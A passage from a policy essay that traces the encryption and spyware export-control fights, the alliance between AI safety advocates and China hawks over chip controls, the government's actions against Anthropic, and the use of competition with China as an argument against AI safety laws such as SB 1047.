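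A developer who wants to publish weights could still argue that a ban could interfere with scientific communication, because researchers study and modify published models. A court that accepted this argument would probably also weigh what the model could do, as the appeals court in Junger's case said judges should do with encryption programs. The government would have a stronger reason to control a model that helped people break into computers than a program that kept messages private.

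The June order raised a different question, because Anthropic keeps its weights secret. With a hosted model, the text that passes between the user and the model is most likely to count as speech. American users could claim a right to receive information, but the order didn't formally forbid them anything; they lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. A court might give weight to that effect, but doing so would go further than the encryption rulings did.

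Export regulations have their own exemption for published material, which covers software that is already widely available. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exemption, but it is hard to apply because Fable 5's millions of users could not obtain a copy of the model. Legion also argued in its lawsuit that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions, but that protection comes from a different statute from the one Commerce used.

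The new classifier has also drawn a free-speech objection. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* criticizes Commerce for privately negotiating which requests a public model would refuse, and quotes Lutnick as saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. A classifier that blocks working attack code is not a very sympathetic example of censorship, and Anthropic already had classifiers of its own. But officials could use the same private pressure to make a model refuse political questions, and then the free-speech argument would be much stronger.

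If a court decided that access to a hosted model is protected speech, the June procedure would be hard to defend, because Lutnick's letter met none of the three conditions for licensing speech that judges applied in the Bernstein case. But the Bernstein court later withdrew its ruling, so Anthropic or its customers could use the ruling's reasoning but couldn't cite it as binding precedent.

A company could avoid the question of whether a model is speech by showing that the government had punished it for its public statements. EFF argues this about the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic and suspects that the export order had the same motive. To defeat the order on this ground, Anthropic would have needed evidence that officials acted out of hostility and not because of the jailbreak.

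## Alliances in the encryption and spyware fights, and what each side got

Civil-liberties groups could rarely defeat a security policy alone, so they looked for partners. They joined software companies against key escrow, negotiated with Congress over a 1994 wiretap law, and in the 2010s supported export controls on spyware. They did best when a powerful partner wanted the same thing or Congress wrote their terms into law, and worst when officials could later decide what the terms meant.

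### Software companies and privacy groups against key escrow

The Clipper chip brought companies and privacy groups together within weeks. In May 1993, a coalition of privacy advocates and companies, including Apple, IBM and Microsoft, wrote to President Clinton with concerns about the chip (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). AT&T belonged to the coalition, although it had agreed to put the chip in its own telephones.

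The companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, and the groups wanted people to be able to talk without the government listening. The companies brought money and access to officials, and the groups brought public opposition. An online petition against Clipper collected more than 50,000 signatures, and only 2 of the 320 comments NIST received on the plan were favourable.

Stewart Baker, the NSA's former top lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that Silicon Valley and the privacy groups are "a very formidable force" together, but the groups are much weaker alone. He doubted that privacy arguments would have defeated key escrow without the companies' warnings about foreign sales. Baker had been on the losing side and had little sympathy for the groups, but Bruce McConnell also remembered officials listening more to industry.

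The groups also depended on companies for money. In 1993 AT&T and Microsoft each gave EFF $75,000, out of total contributions of about $1.05 million (Garfinkel 1994, *Cyberspace confrontation*).

It is hard to find much the groups won that the companies didn't already want. The closest example is the freedom to publish source code, which Daniel Bernstein sued for with EFF's sponsorship. The January 2000 export rules exempted most published code. The exemption mattered more to researchers and volunteers than to Microsoft, but companies had wanted it too.

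However, the groups opposed key escrow more steadily than the companies did. Apple, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and RSA Data Security had all belonged to the 1993 coalition, yet in October 1996 they helped found the Key Recovery Alliance, which grew to more than 50 companies. RSA's Jim Bidzos said key recovery would let companies "take advantage of what governments around the world will allow". In May 1997 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a privacy group, published the technical study that criticized all such schemes, even though industry helped fund CDT and several large companies were working on key recovery.

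The alliance helped end the limits on selling strong encryption, but it did not make companies use encryption to protect their own customers from surveillance. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described PRISM, an NSA programme dating from 2007 that collected emails, chats and photos from the systems of Google, Facebook, Apple and others. Google and Apple denied taking part. Kehl and colleagues write that the leaks badly damaged customers' trust in American technology companies. Privacy groups got wider encryption once it was good for business again, when Apple and Google announced in 2014 that their phones would encrypt stored data by default.

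### The 1994 wiretap law

In the early 1990s the FBI worried that digital telephone networks would be harder to tap, so it asked Congress to require companies to build networks that police could tap. EFF helped defeat several versions of this bill. In 1994 Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, who had also opposed the FBI's proposals, concluded that some version would pass that year. They asked EFF to help them write a narrower one, according to EFF (1994). EFF's policy director, Jerry Berman, worked on the bill while still saying that no such law was necessary. The bill became the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA).

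EFF's staff had two good reasons to bargain. Its director, Drew Taubman, told Garfinkel that many of the group's friends in Congress were retiring or losing their seats, so a later bill might be worse. Blocking the bill also might not have kept the networks private. In a memo that EFF (1994) distributed, Edwards wrote that telephone companies had been meeting with the FBI for over a year to make their systems easier to tap. Participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and protecting privacy was not part of their task.

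The FBI got its tappable networks. The telephone companies got more than $500 million of public money for the changes, whereas earlier versions of the bill would have made them ask for higher customer rates. The privacy groups got several limits:

- The law did not cover email, online services or internet service providers.
- A telephone company did not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it had supplied the encryption and had the information needed to undo it.
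- The police could not carry out wiretaps remotely without the telephone company's knowledge.
- The industry had to publish its wiretapping standards, and anyone could challenge them on privacy grounds before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, or in court.

The encryption exemption kept the wiretap law from becoming a key-escrow law, which was especially valuable in the year the government adopted Clipper.

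The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) opposed the bill, but both houses passed it quickly in October 1994. EPIC's director, Marc Rotenberg, said EFF's objections had gone away once the telephone companies' had. According to EFF (1994), both Berman and the industry's witnesses said at a hearing that September that the FBI hadn't proved its case but that the bill was much better than earlier ones. Telecommunications companies had also given EFF $155,000 in 1993, about 15% of its contributions. This is some evidence that the companies influenced EFF, but the reasons Taubman and Edwards gave for a compromise would have applied without any corporate money.

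The deal split EFF. Many members felt betrayed, and the board decided to stop negotiating over legislation in Washington. In December 1994 Berman and two other senior officials resigned and founded CDT. John Perry Barlow, one of EFF's founders, thought the group deserved more praise than criticism for the compromise, but was dismayed at how much credibility it had lost.

Edwards had assured internet users that the law didn't cover the internet. But the law let the FCC extend the wiretapping duty to services that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. In 2005 the FCC did this for broadband providers and for internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006. The law still didn't cover email and messaging apps, and the encryption exemption remained in place.

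### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 American officials found that hackers had broken into several of the country's telephone companies. The officials called the group Salt Typhoon and linked it to China's government (Michigan Public, *FBI warns Americans to keep their text messages secure*, 2024). An FBI official reportedly said the hackers had obtained call records, some targets' live calls and information from the systems that companies use for court-ordered surveillance (Kowatek, *US recommends encrypted messaging as Chinese hackers linger in telecom networks*).

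On 3 December 2024 Jeff Greene, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told reporters that "Encryption is your friend" (Cooley 2025). VOA's *US cyber watchdog seeks switch to encrypted apps following 'Salt Typhoon' hacks* reports that CISA then advised senior officials and politicians to "Use only end-to-end encrypted communications", which only the sender and recipient can read. An FBI official recommended "responsibly managed encryption", the Bureau's term for encryption that lets a company hand over readable messages under a court order. The agencies agreed on the danger from China but not on whether the police should have access to messages.

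The intrusions support privacy groups' old warning that foreign spies will go after any system built for wiretapping, but they don't prove that CALEA caused the breach. The public accounts don't identify the wiretap systems as the hackers' way in, and telephone companies would have had call records to steal even without CALEA. CALEA's limits had also left companies free to offer the encrypted apps that CISA was now recommending.

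Another of CALEA's protections depended on the FCC. Edwards had written that the law would require telephone companies to protect the privacy and security of communications the police weren't authorized to intercept. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. In November the FCC (2025) withdrew the ruling, saying it had misread the law and was instead working with companies on their security. A dissenting commissioner said nothing in the new order would prevent another attack.

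### Human-rights groups turn to export controls

The groups that campaigned against spyware were risk-reduction advocates, yet they supported export controls, which EFF had fought throughout the 1990s.

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance equipment. Anderson (2015), in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, a joint filing with EFF, Human Rights Watch and three other groups, explains why export licences seemed useful. Legal action against the sellers had produced uncertain results, whereas a licensing rule would let officials refuse a sale to a repressive government and punish companies that sold without permission. Officials would also learn who was buying, even when they approved the sale.

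*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that Privacy International, a British group, and its allies pressed the British government to act. Britain and France then took proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 41 members included Russia. In December 2013 the members agreed to export controls on products connected with "intrusion software" and on systems for large-scale monitoring of internet traffic.

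Omanovic (2013) reported in *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* that the British government described its target as "offensive cyber tools". This was a military description, though the category overlapped with the spyware that worried human-rights groups. The groups were relying on officials with a different job, because Wassenaar exists to prevent destabilizing build-ups of weapons and dual-use goods. SIPRI, a peace research institute, notes that Wassenaar's guidelines on dual-use exports don't mention human rights.

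### A definition that caught security research

Software counted as intrusion software if it did both of the following:

1. It avoided detection by monitoring tools or defeated a device's protections.
2. It took data from the device, or changed how a program ran so that the program would carry out instructions from outside.

The controls covered products designed to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, such as the kits that companies sold to police and intelligence agencies. They also covered the technology needed to develop intrusion software, but not the software itself.

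Security researchers do much of the same work for a different purpose. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often proves it is real by writing an exploit, code that uses the flaw to get past a protection and run outside instructions. Such an exploit could meet both parts of the definition, and the knowledge needed to write it could count as controlled technology. Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their own networks with similar tools. The definition covered code based on what it did, regardless of who would use it or whether the device's owner had agreed.

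The control on internet monitoring was narrower because it covered only products that performed every function on a list. Most later objections were to the intrusion controls.

The human-rights groups warned early that broadly worded controls could stifle security research. In May 2014 several of them joined Anderson (2014) in writing *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes*, which praised the American government for acting but asked officials to exempt published and mass-market software and to keep the new controls separate from those on encryption. That December, Human Rights Watch (2014) and its allies urged Wassenaar's members to go further against spyware.

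### The American draft of 2015

Officials mostly ignored these warnings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed the following:

- Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada.
- The rule would cover penetration-testing products and companies' private research on security flaws.
- The usual exemption for mass-market software would not apply.
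- Officials could ask an applicant for source code.
- The bureau would normally refuse licences for tools that could use zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about.

According to Hinck, the deemed-export rule could also apply to exploits, so a researcher might have needed permission to show one to a foreign colleague in the next office.

The old encryption rules directly influenced the draft. The bureau justified removing the mass-market exemption by saying that the exemption already excluded encryption software. Products containing encryption would still have to go through the existing review, which involved an office at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters.

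The draft rule included human rights among the foreign-policy interests that officials would weigh case by case. It was strictest on private researchers, for whom the groups had wanted looser controls, while sales to the governments of Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand would get favourable treatment. The bureau conceded that the rule's impact was "unknown to BIS".

Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye objected, as did the people who had wanted spyware controls. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* complained that the draft had no strong, clear protection for research. The joint filing of July 2015 asked the bureau to restore the mass-market exemption, broadly permit sales of testing tools to private users, and limit controls to technology going to governments or intended for military or police use. It also pointed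 out that a rule stricter than other countries' would burden American researchers without restraining foreign spyware sellers.

The same month, a leak from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, showed that its customers included Bahrain, Ethiopia, Sudan and Uzbekistan. The leak strengthened the case for controlling spyware while human-rights groups were criticizing the rule meant to control it.

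### The 2017 revision and what followed

After receiving many hostile comments, the Commerce Department withdrew the draft. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said the United States had proposed removing Wassenaar's controls on technology for developing intrusion software and would discuss problems with the remaining controls. Carnegie observed that the argument over research had sometimes obscured the human-rights problem, and that this problem remained unsolved.

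Wassenaar's members had to agree unanimously to any change, and the American negotiators failed to persuade them in December 2016. Two outside security experts, Katie Moussouris and Iain Mulholland, had joined the talks that June, as Moussouris recounts in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. In December 2017 the members accepted narrower wording:

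- The software control now applied to products designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of everything designed to operate or communicate with it.
- Software that installed updates authorized by a system's owner or operator was exempt.
- The technology controls no longer applied to reporting security flaws or responding to cyberattacks.
- Governments kept the right to check that people who used these last exemptions qualified for them.

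Researchers got much of what they asked for, though Hinck doubted that the changes protected every legitimate security tool. None of the changes added a human-rights test. The two outside experts had worked on security flaws and cyberattacks, and the new text solved problems in their field.

Commerce's own version of the controls took effect in March 2022. It exempted most exports of these tools but still required licences for many sales to governments that Commerce considered risky, which was close to what the human-rights groups had requested in 2015. In November 2021 Commerce had also restricted American exports to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. Naming a company avoided having to define its code, but did not restrict sellers that officials had not named.

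Little evidence suggests that the Wassenaar controls reduced abuse. The European Union has controlled intrusion software since 2015, but according to Hinck, reports of European companies selling spyware to Middle Eastern dictatorships continued. Wassenaar can't bind its members, and a licence requirement doesn't stop a government from approving a sale. Nobody knows how often officials refused a licence, or how often companies didn't attempt a sale because they expected a refusal.

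### What decided the results

EFF's staff helped write CALEA's limits, while the human-rights groups could only comment on a definition that governments had written. Good wording was not enough if officials could change what it covered. CALEA's encryption exemption left officials almost nothing to decide and has lasted more than 30 years. Its internet exclusion held fully for only 11 years, because CALEA also let the FCC extend the law's coverage. The spyware controls gave officials the most discretion, since each government decided which sales to allow, even if its own companies sold spyware.

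The weaker partner's ability to leave an alliance mattered most before a decision was final. EFF could have opposed the wiretap bill, but the threat was weak because the bill's sponsors expected some version to pass anyway. The human-rights groups could turn against the 2015 draft rule because Commerce had published it for comment. Commerce noted that the law didn't require this, and in October 2022 it imposed its chip limits before taking comments. Leaving helped stop a rule that would have harmed security research, but it didn't get the groups a rule that restrained spyware.

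Industry's position explains the results almost as well. Companies opposed key escrow and the 2015 draft, and both proposals failed. The wiretap law passed after Congress offered the telephone companies public money. Even the law's encryption exemption suited those companies, which would otherwise have had to find a way to decrypt their customers' messages. Three cases, with many of the same groups in each, are too few to separate the effect of good drafting from that of a powerful ally.

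## The alliance between AI safety advocates and China hawks

In the encryption fights, people who feared harm to the public mostly opposed the security agencies, but many people who fear an AI catastrophe have worked alongside officials who want to keep China behind. Their biggest joint achievement was the October 2022 chip export controls, which grew out of a think tank and a national commission where both groups had worked.

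### A think tank and a commission

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Further grants brought the total to more than $100 million, according to CSET. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research arm of the US intelligence agencies and had worked at Oxford studying threats to human survival.

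Open Philanthropy's published reasons for funding CSET were not hawkish and did not mention export controls. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that national-security officials often care too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. The foundation wanted well-informed advisers in place before the government made large decisions about AI, but worried that CSET might attract regulators' attention too early.

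Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired. In its 2021 final report, NSCAI said the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chips. *Chapter 14* recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan normally refuse to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. For AI chips themselves, it proposed only reporting requirements and limits on particular uses, to prevent human-rights violations. The commission also advised against cutting most research ties with China, and noted that 85% to 90% of Chinese doctoral students at American universities stayed in the country after graduating.

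### The officials behind the 2022 rules

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, gives the fullest account of who wrote the rules. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had co-written reports at CSET urging tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire had led research at the commission. These four and Matheny had all joined the Biden administration by 2021.

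They had instructions to work on chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition. The plan then grew to cover AI chips, well beyond the commission's advice. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who got the departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said the group took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* makes the stronger allegation that the 2022 rules "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET, and that effective altruists had used their access to push a hawkish agenda. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and its donors have funded much of the work on AI safety.

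The grants, reports and government jobs are well documented, but there is little documentation that the think tank directed the policy. The first Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from American technology, blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Dutch to withhold their best machines. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, backed the chip plan, and China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 made officials hurry. CSET's alumni also had different motives. Matheny came to AI through concern about existential risk, whereas Chhabra talks mostly about China's army. Safety donors paid for an institution where people developed a hawkish policy, but there is no good evidence that the donors asked for that policy.

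CSET's defenders reply that much of its early research argued against inflated claims about China. They say the researchers found Chinese AI less advanced than Washington believed, and that some of them feared false alarms would start an arms race. Helen Toner, who moved from Open Philanthropy to CSET, has often written against hawkish views of China. This is a good answer to the charge that CSET was simply anti-Chinese, but a weaker one on export controls, which some of the same people supported. They could consistently oppose an arms race and support export controls, because a chip limit sets China back without directly speeding up American AI, while a spending race would speed up AI in both countries.

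### The safety case for export controls

Advocates' most basic argument is that restricting chips limits how many developers can build a leading model. With fewer developers, there are fewer chances for someone to release a dangerous model and fewer parties to any later agreement. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* compares this with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It also concedes that people who want fewer developers can still disagree about who they should be, and that American researchers tend to assume the answer is the United States and its allies.

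Another argument is that a lead over China gives American companies time for safety work. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, an American company could in principle spend several months testing a new model and still be ahead. But its closest rivals are usually other American companies, which the chip controls don't slow down. The lead therefore gives them time for safety work only if something such as a law or an agreement makes them all wait together.

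Export controls could also give the United States something to trade. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in 2024 that a group of democracies build AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and then offer them a share of the benefits in return for political change. A government more worried about accidents could offer chips in return for safety inspections. So far the United States has traded controls for other concessions. In May 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and in July it lifted the restriction after Beijing agreed to resume some exports of rare earths, minerals used in electronics and weapons.

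The case for controls depends on how dangerous Chinese models would be without them. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* itself saw no clear safety need to hold back the Chinese models of its day. It suggested stopping chip sales but letting Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, with some monitoring for dangerous work. The July 2026 hacking tests of Kimi K3 make the danger look more serious.

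Safety groups presented their proposals to the second Trump administration in the administration's own terms. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, now recommended mandatory off-switches to protect "the presidency from loss of control". It also asked for export controls on advanced AI models, and had earlier supported the ENFORCE Act, an export-control bill. The Center for AI Safety based its advice on a paper that its founder, Dan Hendrycks, had written with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI. The programme included tighter chip controls and location checks, under the headings of nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness.

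### The hawks' case

Chhabra, who now runs national security policy at Anthropic, set out the hawks' reasoning in a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He argued that Chinese technology companies can't refuse to help China's military, so any AI they build will reach it. In his view, China has talent, money and electricity, and mainly lacks chips. He argued that Beijing will replace American chips as soon as it can, whatever Washington sells it, so the United States should use its advantage while it lasts. Chhabra thought AI could become transformative within about three years and said "we shouldn't try to make this a close race".

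He also acknowledged that the public and private arguments of 2022 differed. The easiest argument to explain at the time was that China used advanced chips to model nuclear weapons. He said this was true, but not on a scale that export controls would much affect. Officials were also thinking about where AI was heading. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, is more dismissive of the military rationale. He told The Wire China that it is "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the real aim is economic competition.

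Some China hawks would reject certain measures even if they helped the United States keep its lead in AI. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* warns that the United States could come to depend on the Chinese Communist Party for essential AI systems, but adds that "we cannot become China" through censorship and mass surveillance. This argument resembles a civil-liberties argument more than a safety one, though it could justify some of the same limits on companies.

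### Where they part

The alliance works for measures that slow China. It breaks down over measures that would slow the United States or help China:

- **Slowing at home.** Advocates would hold back an American model that failed its safety tests, and hawks mostly wouldn't.
- **Sharing safety methods.** Advocates gain if Chinese developers make fewer mistakes, since an accident in China could harm everyone. Hawks can answer that a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better military tool.
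- **A mutual pause.** Advocates see a pause that both countries could verify as one of the best possible outcomes. Hawks expect China to cheat, or to use the time to catch up.

The argument over sharing is already public. Conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing AI cooperation on a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

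But the hawks' position depends partly on who is negotiating. In May 2026 President Trump said he and Xi Jinping had discussed working together on guardrails for AI. The America First Policy Institute's *Safeguarding the Homeland* lists a commentary from that week suggesting that Trump's AI diplomacy might earn him the Nobel Peace Prize. A president the hawks trust may be able to make agreements they would condemn from anyone else.

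### Gains and losses

| | State of things in December 2026 | How much the alliance had to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain: chip controls | In force, but looser for some chips | A lot |
| Gain: staff and hearings | Still strong in Congress and think tanks, weaker in the White House | A lot |
| Gain: government testing | Voluntary, with pressure behind it | Unclear |
| Loss: safety institutes | Renamed and refocused on security | Probably little |
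| Loss: Chinese researchers' trust | Damaged, by individual accounts | Some |
| Loss: security powers used on Anthropic | Courts divided | Little |

The chip controls are the AI safety advocates' largest gain and the one they have the least power to keep. The Wire China reported that by September 2025 the Trump administration had closed the White House directorate that shaped the controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had lost at least 30% of its export policy and licensing staff. A year later, the America First Policy Institute's *AI and Emerging Technology* noted that powerful AI chips were "moving into China again".

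Safety advocates' gains extended beyond export policy to staffing. The Horizon Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In an interview published by The Cipher Brief (2024), Buchanan said of the Biden administration's AI policy as a whole, "It was written by the same people." So the officials who restricted chips also worked on domestic safeguards. Those safeguards were fragile, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Congress kept holding hearings, but hawks often chose the subject. In April 2026, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, testified to the House committee on China about Chinese efforts to acquire American AI illicitly.

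Government testing of AI models has grown. By May 2026, before the June executive order, Google, Microsoft, xAI and others had agreed to give officials early access to their models for security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Safety advocates had wanted this for years, but AI models had also become much better at hacking, which gave the government its own reason to review them early.

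### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose new duties included assessing foreign AI systems. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

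It is hard to blame the alliance for this. The Trump administration disliked the word "safety" for its own reasons, and a security mission may have saved the American institute from closure. In its 2025 proposals, the Center for AI Safety had itself suggested repositioning the institute. Both governments still test models for the dangers that worry safety advocates most, as they did with Kimi K3. But the narrower mission matters for risks with no obvious enemy behind them, such as a model that misleads its developers, because a security agency can more easily stop working on these when money is short.

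### Distrust among Chinese researchers

The evidence here comes from individual accounts. Zilan Qian, whose essay prompted *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, described American researchers who told Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls, assuming the colleagues would approve. Qian argued that calling the controls "AI safety" makes Chinese researchers suspicious of safety work in general. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people arguing for guardrails in China.

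That line came from the administration, not the safety movement, and no survey shows how common such distrust is. But Chinese researchers can hardly be expected to tell an American who wants to slow all dangerous AI from one who wants to slow China's when both support the same rule.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic had done more than most AI companies to earn the hawks' goodwill. Amodei had warned that China could overtake the United States "economically and militarily", the company had hired Chhabra, and it had a Defense Department contract. It then asked for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of government systems.

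Courts have split over the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

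The case shows that a hawkish record gives a company little protection once it tries to limit what the military may do. It doesn't show that working with hawks caused the designation, because the Pentagon would have had these powers without any alliance. The appeals court's reasoning may matter more in the long run. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk, but developers need that same ability in order to repair or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in June.

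### Defenders and critics

Defenders of the alliance argue that controls on China were coming anyway, so it was better for people who understood AI risk to help write them. EFF's staff reasoned the same way when they helped write the 1994 wiretap law. Defenders also argue that containing China is compatible with cooperating with it. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* points out that different organizations can do the two jobs. The think tank RAND works on controls, while the evaluator METR and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers. Some of those talks, on company safety frameworks, succeeded while the controls were in force. The essay also says that Chinese companies have their own reasons not to build something they can't control, and calls the idea that they need Western instruction "ridiculous".

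Critics think the alliance lent credibility to a false story about a race with China. An article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that China isn't racing for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the way Washington imagines. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the article, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because believing in the race could bring it about. Companies have also used the story to argue against safety laws.

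Both sides have trouble showing what would have happened without the alliance. If controls were coming anyway, the alliance did little harm but also deserves less credit for them. If hawks and companies would have talked about a race without any help, the critics can't blame safety advocates for much of the damage. The advocates most plausibly influenced the extension of controls to AI chips, so credit and blame are easiest to assign there. On China's intentions, the critics have good evidence about official plans, but plans can change. The five-year plan that Beijing published in March 2026 does mention exploring paths to general AI, in cautious terms.

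### Humans First

Most recently, AI safety advocates have allied with the populist right. Joe Allen, a former editor on Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, began talks with Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety in mid-2025. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague registered what became Humans First, and the center gave it a start-up loan, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The group launched in March with a left wing and a right wing. In April it became purely conservative under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organize the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Allen, who had wanted a group outside party politics, left.

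In May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of powerful models before release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also signed, as did pastors and regional activists (The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*). The letter compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and it attacked the "unelected elites" who run AI companies. Two weeks later Trump signed the June order, which kept testing voluntary. The White House had already been considering tougher rules before the letter, so the signers can't claim much credit for the order.

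Opponents call Humans First "astroturf", meaning a donors' campaign disguised as a popular movement. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between late 2022 and early 2024. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that her group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not funded the center for several years. She has also said that Humans First has still not repaid the center's loan, but would not give the amount. The center clearly had a role in founding the group, but that doesn't make the group's supporters fake. At a July protest against a data centre in New Jersey, most of the protesters Transformer interviewed had come because of the data centre and knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

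The partnership has not won over the right as a whole. Conservative outlets have disavowed the group, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Other safety campaigners are trying a similar approach with more money. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

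In October Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that proposes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). A risk-reduction advocate would have wanted what the May letter requested even if China had no AI industry. Export controls can serve either to reduce risk or to counter China. Visa restrictions are harder to defend as a safety measure, because foreign researchers work on making AI safe as well as more powerful. Even the 2021 commission, which wanted special checks on students with ties to foreign militaries, thought the United States should keep attracting China's best talent.

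## Competition with China as an argument against AI safety rules

The goal of keeping the United States ahead of China in AI is a reason both to slow China down and to avoid slowing American companies down. Safety advocates used the first argument to support chip controls. Companies and the Trump administration have used the second to oppose safety rules, with more success at the federal level than in the states.

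### From Facebook to SB 1047

The argument predates today's chatbots. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if Congress restricted work on technologies like facial recognition. The senators were questioning him about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. By 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had noticed that talk of an AI arms race was spreading, mostly from technology companies and the defence establishment.

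At Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, China also served as an example of bad regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of those hearings, quotes a speaker who warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". So opponents could criticize a rule both for helping China and for resembling Chinese regulation.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have been the first American law to make AI companies test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting mainly that it regulated models based on their cost and size instead of how people used them. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* points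 out that opponents had also made ordinary economic arguments. There is little evidence that the China argument led to the veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

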